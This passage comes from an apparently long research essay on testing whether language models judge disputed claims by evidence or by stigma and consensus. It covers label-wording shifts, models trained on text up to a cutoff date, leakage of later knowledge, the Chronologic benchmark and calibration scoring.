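A test needs several wordings of each claim. A tester could ask neutrally whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, then use a stigmatizing wording ("Is the conspiracy theory of a laboratory accident true?") and a flattering one ("Is the long-suppressed theory of a laboratory accident true?"). The tester would ask each version with and without a date. A dated question has to specify whether it is about the evidence at the time or about what experts were saying, because the applicability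 gap doesn't distinguish between them.

Small differences in wording can change a question's meaning. When Yakura and colleagues asked the older model about a woman who chose "to end a pregnancy", it responded as if the phrase meant childbirth until they added "deliberately".

Researchers can read the probabilities an open-weight model assigns to tokens. With a closed model, they can ask several times for a number from 0 to 100 and average the replies. They should count refusals separately. Yakura and colleagues restricted GPT-5.5 to two choices because it avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 trial answers to their questions. This restriction suited their experiment, but in a test of stigma it would hide part of the behaviour under study.

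The effect of a label is

shift = log(odds with the stigmatizing wording) − log(odds with the neutral wording).

If calling a claim a "conspiracy theory" lowers a model's probability for it from 20 to 10 per cent, the odds fall from 1/4 to 1/9, a shift of −0.81 in natural log-odds. The label adds no evidence about a claim the model already knows well, so the shift for such a claim should be close to zero. Some drop is reasonable for an unfamiliar claim, since most disreputable claims are false. A large drop on a well-known claim with good evidence would be a clear fault.

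### Putting a date on a reversal

A study of high-temperature superconductivity shows one way to date such changes. Physicists still disagree about why some materials conduct electricity without resistance at unexpectedly high temperatures. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) collected 179,538 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year. They identified nine rival explanations by clustering the abstracts and having experts refine the result. GPT-5 mini, guided by about 25 worked examples from experts, then scored each paper from 0 to 5 on how far it supported each explanation.

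In the 5,446 papers with a score above zero, the older explanation, that crystal vibrations pair up electrons, lost its dominance after physicists discovered copper-based superconductors in the late 1980s. The researchers rescored 50 papers using reworded instructions, reworded abstracts, different sampling settings and other models. The pattern mostly held, and changing the model made the largest difference. But all the models came from OpenAI, so they might share a bias.

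A test that uses a stigmatized claim would need separate counts for each month, to show a change when it happened. The superconductivity study's curves of relative support add up all the papers to date, which hides a recent change. In the earlier example of 1,200 documents, 70 per cent of the late ones call the claim plausible, but only 25 per cent of all the documents do.

In one analysis, the researchers also multiplied each paper's score by its citations and by a factor that favours newer techniques. With their setting, a technique introduced in 1986 counts about 14 per cent as much as one introduced in 2026. Both adjustments would distort an estimate of when a claim was stigmatised, because people cite a paper less when it is disreputable, and a new technique can be applied to poor data.

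Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully separate findings from authors' interpretations. A better method would score each document twice, once for what its data imply and once for how it treats people who believe the claim. Researchers could define the reversal as the interval in which the monthly score moves from a quarter to three quarters of the way between its old and new levels. This interval should be short and around May 2021 for the acceptability of the laboratory hypothesis, but would probably cover several years for social priming. People should check a sample of the scores with the documents' dates and publishers hidden.

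### Why hindsight spoils the test

A current model's training data includes WHO's later change of position on airborne spread. If the model gives a sensible answer about how likely airborne spread was in April 2020, that answer could be based on evidence from the choir outbreak or on how the dispute ended. Telling the model to forget everything after April 2020 doesn't solve this because, as Yakura and colleagues point out, such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when its connection to the question is indirect.

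Finance researchers call this lookahead bias, and have measured it by having models forecast share returns from old news. *DatedGPT* compares models whose training data ended the year before the news with a version whose data ended in 2024, which scored the news from every year. For its instruction-following models, the average return on the resulting trades rose from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) with the later version. An older series, ChronoGPT, showed no such gain, and *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) found only modest bias in the same kind of task. Hindsight may matter more in a scientific dispute, because later articles are more likely to recount how WHO changed its position than how a share price moved on one day.

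In a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans proposed training a model only on text from before a chosen date, then testing it on what happened next, as traders test a strategy on old prices. One of his examples is a model whose training data ends in 2019 and so contains nothing about the pandemic. Researchers could give this model evidence from 2020 as it accumulated and ask it to predict the following months.

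Researchers could use the same model to measure how much weight it gives to authority. They would give it the documents available in April 2020, including the report of the choir outbreak and WHO's "NOT airborne" post, and ask for the probability of airborne spread. They would then remove WHO's name, or the post's request to help stop misinformation, and ask again. Any change in the answer would come from the source or the stigma, because the model couldn't know who turned out to be right.

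Training a separate large model for every date is expensive. Evans suggests training one model in date order and splitting it at the cutoff, so that one copy repeats the old text while the other continues on newer text. A cheaper alternative is to label every document with its date and ask a single model to answer as of a given year, but later knowledge could still affect its answers.

### Models for each year

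In *SciTBERT*, Gebhart and Funk (2026) trained 13 models from scratch on scientific papers, patents and educational web pages, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2025. Each model has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because a tokenizer built from later text would reveal which words became common after the model's cutoff. The models are encoders, which turn a document into a list of numbers instead of writing an answer.

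Researchers cannot compare these numbers directly across years because the tokenizers differ. They could still check, within each year's model, whether sentences about a laboratory origin lie closer to sentences about hoaxes or to those about open scientific questions, and then compare the rankings. A move towards the open questions in 2021 would suggest that the model had picked up the change in acceptability.

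An older series of models shows how to follow a single word over time. In *Towards understanding evolution of science through language model series*, Dong, Lyu and Ke (2025) trained a model on physics, mathematics and computer science papers up to 2008, then updated it with one year of papers at a time until 2020. They left a blank in a sentence about image-recognition systems and compared the probabilities that successive models gave to AlexNet and its newer rival ResNet as the missing word. The probabilities across the series tracked the competition between the two systems, while a single model trained on all the years at once gave 45 per cent to ResNet and 18 per cent to AlexNet.

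The same method could compare "baseless" with "plausible" in a sentence about a laboratory origin. It would need a new series of models trained on news and medical text, preferably with monthly cutoffs. Training each month's model from scratch would avoid the need to update an older model, which makes it hard to predict what the model will forget. Dong and colleagues found that their later models got worse at identifying the broad field of old papers but better at identifying the narrow one.

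Models trained only on text up to a set date are getting better at writing answers. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes such models with up to four billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens, that approach the language comprehension of unrestricted models such as Gemma-3-4B. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) adds models that follow instructions, including one whose language training and instruction tuning both used only text up to 1999. These models are all still far smaller than the leading chatbots, so a failure to weigh evidence might reflect their size instead of their training text.

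### How later text leaks in

The largest vintage models use much older text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web pages. Comparing these two models is fairer than comparing talkie with a commercial chatbot, though their training texts differ in quality and subject as well as date.

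Some later information got into talkie's training data. An earlier version of the model showed knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the released version can give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such information can get in through modern introductions to old books or wrong dates in catalogues. Modern software for reading scanned pages also sometimes inserts modern facts, so talkie's developers used older software, even though it makes more spelling errors.

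In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe another way for later text to leak into training data, which they found while building TypewriterLM, a model with seven billion weights. Some library records list a journal under the date of its first volume, so an issue published decades later can be mistaken for text from before 1913. Two leaked facts, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, came from such volumes.

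They measured leakage in two ways. One is the model's surprise at a sentence describing a historical event, in bits per byte:

surprise = −Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

TypewriterLM's surprise begins to rise for events around 1913 and stays higher for later ones, as it should, while a modern model's surprise stays nearly flat. The other measure is how often a model can add correct information about an event. The table gives the results under the more lenient of two scoring rules.

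| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, post-trained | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, post-trained | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

A low figure in the last column is weak evidence against leakage if the model also knows almost nothing about earlier events, as with TimeCapsuleLLM. Even a clean result doesn't prove that nothing leaked. Under the stricter rule, talkie recalled none of 1,025 later events, although its developers had already found later facts in it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes Polish models trained on text up to 1918, also reports that a risk of leakage remained after an audit.

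Leaked attitudes are a bigger problem than leaked facts for a test of acceptability. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values are hard to detect because someone has to draw out particular answers and judge them. These values can also enter during post-training. Talkie's developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and an earlier version answered in lists after this training. TypewriterLM's developers restricted the answers in its instruction data to words from an old source passage plus a short list of common words. This keeps out modern vocabulary but may not keep out modern choices about which passages make good answers. Testing the models before post-training would avoid any values introduced at that stage.

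### Chronologic

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer questions as people did between 1831 and 1930. Its 866 questions come from 187 texts, and each specifies a setting. One asks how an Indian nationalist historian in 1922 would have judged the importance of Thomas Macaulay, a British official, to Western education in India. The historian credited Indians with starting it first. One wrong answer comes from a British colonial commission of 1882, which credited Macaulay.

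The commission's answer is wrong only for that speaker. A test of acceptability also needs to specify the speaker, since an aerosol researcher and a WHO official would have answered differently in April 2020. The benchmark also includes 62 questions that the model should decline to answer because nobody knew the answers at the time.

Which model does best depends on the scoring method. When the researchers compared the probabilities that open-weight models gave to authentic and wrong answers, talkie did best, with a Brier score of 0.157 against 0.163 for its modern twin. On questions with missing words or sentences, it gave the authentic text a higher probability than the wrong answers 39.5 per cent of the time, against 18.2 per cent for the twin. When models wrote their own answers to these questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 93.0 out of 100 and the post-trained talkie scored 6.3.

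GPT-6 Astra has read later histories of the period and can reason about what the question requires. Its high score shows that it can imitate people of a given date well, but not that it would have judged a dispute well at the time. On passages written for a particular social setting, no model scored above 71.7, on a scale where authentic answers average 90. Underwood and colleagues found that recent models exaggerate the differences between the period and the present, for example by making women in novels too pious. A chatbot asked how people discussed the laboratory hypothesis in 2020 might also make those people sound more hostile or fearful than they were.

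*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, reproduced the style of the period much better than a present-day model but wrote less coherently than GPT-4o.

### Moral judgements from before 1931

Yakura and colleagues used the screened poll questions in an experiment on people's views of the past. They randomly assigned 240 participants to talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and to predict how that model would judge practices such as married women's paid work and interracial marriage. Before and after, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people a hundred years ago had valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who used talkie and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5.

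This shows that talkie changed people's impressions of the past, but not that its answers represent the past accurately. Yakura and colleagues compared eight of its judgements with old polls, and five matched the majority. Coin flips would match at least five about 36 per cent of the time. The polls also began after talkie's cutoff, so a mismatch could mean that opinion had changed in between.

The experiment is useful here mainly for its method. Yakura and colleagues asked for each judgement 25 times and normally used the side that the model took most often. They also list what a researcher has to establish: which records the model learned from, whether the cutoff holds for the whole system, whether the wording produced the answer, and how else the model differs from the comparison model. The last is the hardest to establish. GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in size, style and training as well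 as date, so they suggest using talkie's modern twin next time.

Even a perfect vintage model that ended in April 2020 couldn't recover the doubts that virologists kept to themselves.

### Invented text with a known truth

To control what people keep to themselves, researchers have to invent the world that the training text describes. The experiments with synthetic biographies varied the order and dates of facts, and other experiments have varied style and frequency. An experiment on stigma could combine these factors.

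Each of its 3,200 claims would link an invented plant to an invented illness, and half of the claims would be true. Each claim has 200 documents of about 150 tokens. In 20 of these documents, someone reports a trial without giving an opinion. If the claim is true, 16 of the trials find that the plant causes the illness, and if it is false, four do. The other 180 documents give opinions, which vary in four ways.

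| Factor | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 90 support the claim, 90 dismiss it | 18 support it, 162 dismiss it |
| Date | Most support comes from the later decade | Most support comes from the earlier decade |
| Formality | Dismissals read like newspapers, support like forum posts | The reverse |
| Stigma | Dismissals call the claim a discredited myth | Dismissals only deny it |

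Including both true and false claims gives 32 combinations of 100 claims each, and the documents total about 96 million tokens. Researchers would shuffle these documents into about two billion tokens of other text and train a model with about 110 million weights on the result. They would then ask the model whether each plant causes the illness.

If the model treats every document as one vote, the probability that it answers "yes" will be 53 per cent for true claims and 47 per cent for false ones when opinion is evenly split. When opinion is mostly dismissive, the figures will be 17 and 11 per cent. Whether a claim is true changes the probability by six percentage points, while the number of dismissals changes it by 36.

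A model that weighed the trials should be nearly certain of the claim, whatever opinions people express. If each trial has an 80 per cent chance of being right, each favourable one multiplies the odds by 4 and each unfavourable one divides them by 4. Sixteen favourable trials and four unfavourable ones therefore multiply the odds by 4¹², or about 17 million. A model this small will probably be much closer to counting votes.

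Earlier results suggest that newspaper-style dismissals will lower the probability further, and that after shuffled training, dates will make little difference to the answers to undated questions. Nobody has measured the effect of stigma markers such as "a discredited myth". If the model learns no more from them than from a plain denial, the two versions will give the same answers. A lower probability with the markers would be direct evidence that contemptuous language has its own effect.

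The experiment is large enough to detect a small effect. If probabilities typically vary by 30 points between claims, comparing 1,600 claims that have a feature with 1,600 that don't gives a standard error of about one point. Comparing one combination with another gives a standard error of about four points. Researchers should train at least five models, assigning the claims to different combinations each time, because one training run may be unusual.

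Researchers could then introduce a new plant in the prompt and call its link to an illness a discredited myth. In this corpus, half of the claims with that label are true, so the label should not change the model's answer. In a second corpus, 95 per cent of the labelled claims would be false, which may be more typical of disreputable claims in real life. There, the label should lower the model's probability to about 5 per cent if it has no other evidence, but 16 favourable trials out of 20 should overturn that judgement. A model that passed both tests would have learned to give weight to a bad reputation only when it is informative.

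Testing whether a model accounts for people who stay silent requires a separate version of the test, using claims that have not been studied in trials. In half of the cases, few of the invented writers believe the claim, and in the other half, many believe it but keep quiet. Both kinds of case produce 18 documents supporting the claim and 162 dismissing it, but only the second kind includes news reports of people losing their jobs for supporting it. If the model is less confident in the dismissals when those reports are present, it has learned to allow for social pressure.

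A failure in a small model wouldn't show that a leading one would fail, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment at several model sizes. Success wouldn't show that a model handles real text well either, because nobody assigns stigma at random in real text and models seem to store its conflicts less neatly. The experiment can show whether a mechanism exists, but estimating its strength in a commercial model would require testing real claims.

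### Scoring claims that nobody has settled

The laboratory-origin question has no established answer against which to grade a model. Grading against the majority view would reward a model for following the consensus, when part of the purpose is to find out whether it can do better than the consensus.

Researchers can score a model's calibration, the match between its probabilities and how often it is right. They can't measure this from a single open question, but vintage models can help. Researchers could ask a model whose training data ended in April 2020 about questions that were open then and have since been settled, such as whether COVID-19 was airborne. Among 20 claims rated at 70 per cent, chance alone would typically move the share of true ones by about 10 points, compared with about three points among 200 claims. Calibration on these claims may still not carry over to the laboratory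 question, because settled disputes may be the easier ones.

Current models can also predict related events, such as whether anyone will publish evidence by the end of 2028 that an animal was infected in late 2019. One can also compare a model's estimates with the anonymous survey of virologists, in which the experts gave a research accident an average probability of 21 per cent. An estimate of 2 or 90 per cent would need good reasons, though the survey measures informed opinion and not the truth.

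Consistency is easier to check. The probabilities a model gives to a natural origin, a research accident and anything else should add up to 100 per cent. It shouldn't rate a laboratory accident as more likely than laboratory involvement of any kind. Its answers should also agree across languages and neutral wordings. These checks can reveal a bad model, but passing them doesn't show that a model is good, because one that always gave an accident 1 per cent and a natural origin 99 per cent would pass them all.

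The most informative test is whether new evidence changes a model's odds by the right factor. Suppose a model gives an accidental origin a probability of 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. Evidence four times as likely under an accidental origin as under a natural one should raise the probability to 50 per cent. Equally strong evidence for a natural origin should lower it to about 6 per cent. A model that drops to 6 per cent but rises only to 25 per cent is discounting evidence for the stigmatized side.

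Researchers could state the likelihoods in an invented case. For the real pandemic, they could ask the model to imagine a virus sample dated November 2019 in a Wuhan laboratory freezer, or a farm animal infected that same month. People will disagree about how much each finding should change the model's probability, but most will agree on the direction, so researchers can score the model on that. The model's probability should also stay the same when researchers add the words "conspiracy theory" to a report or change its date without changing its data.

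Written answers need a different kind of scoring, because two good answers can put the emphasis in different places. For their harder questions, Underwood and colleagues had a language model compare each answer with several authentic and wrong ones. They converted the results into strengths *s*, using a formula in which answer *i* beats answer *j* with probability

*s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

Researchers calibrated the scale by holding back one authentic answer at a time and scoring it as if a model had written it. For the laboratory question, they could collect careful answers from virologists and from critics such as Weissman, then check whether the judge accepts held-back answers from both groups.

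A language model used as a judge may share the biases of the models it scores. People from both sides of the dispute should therefore grade a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Where they disagree about what counts as fair, researchers should publish both sets of grades, since an average would hide the disagreement.
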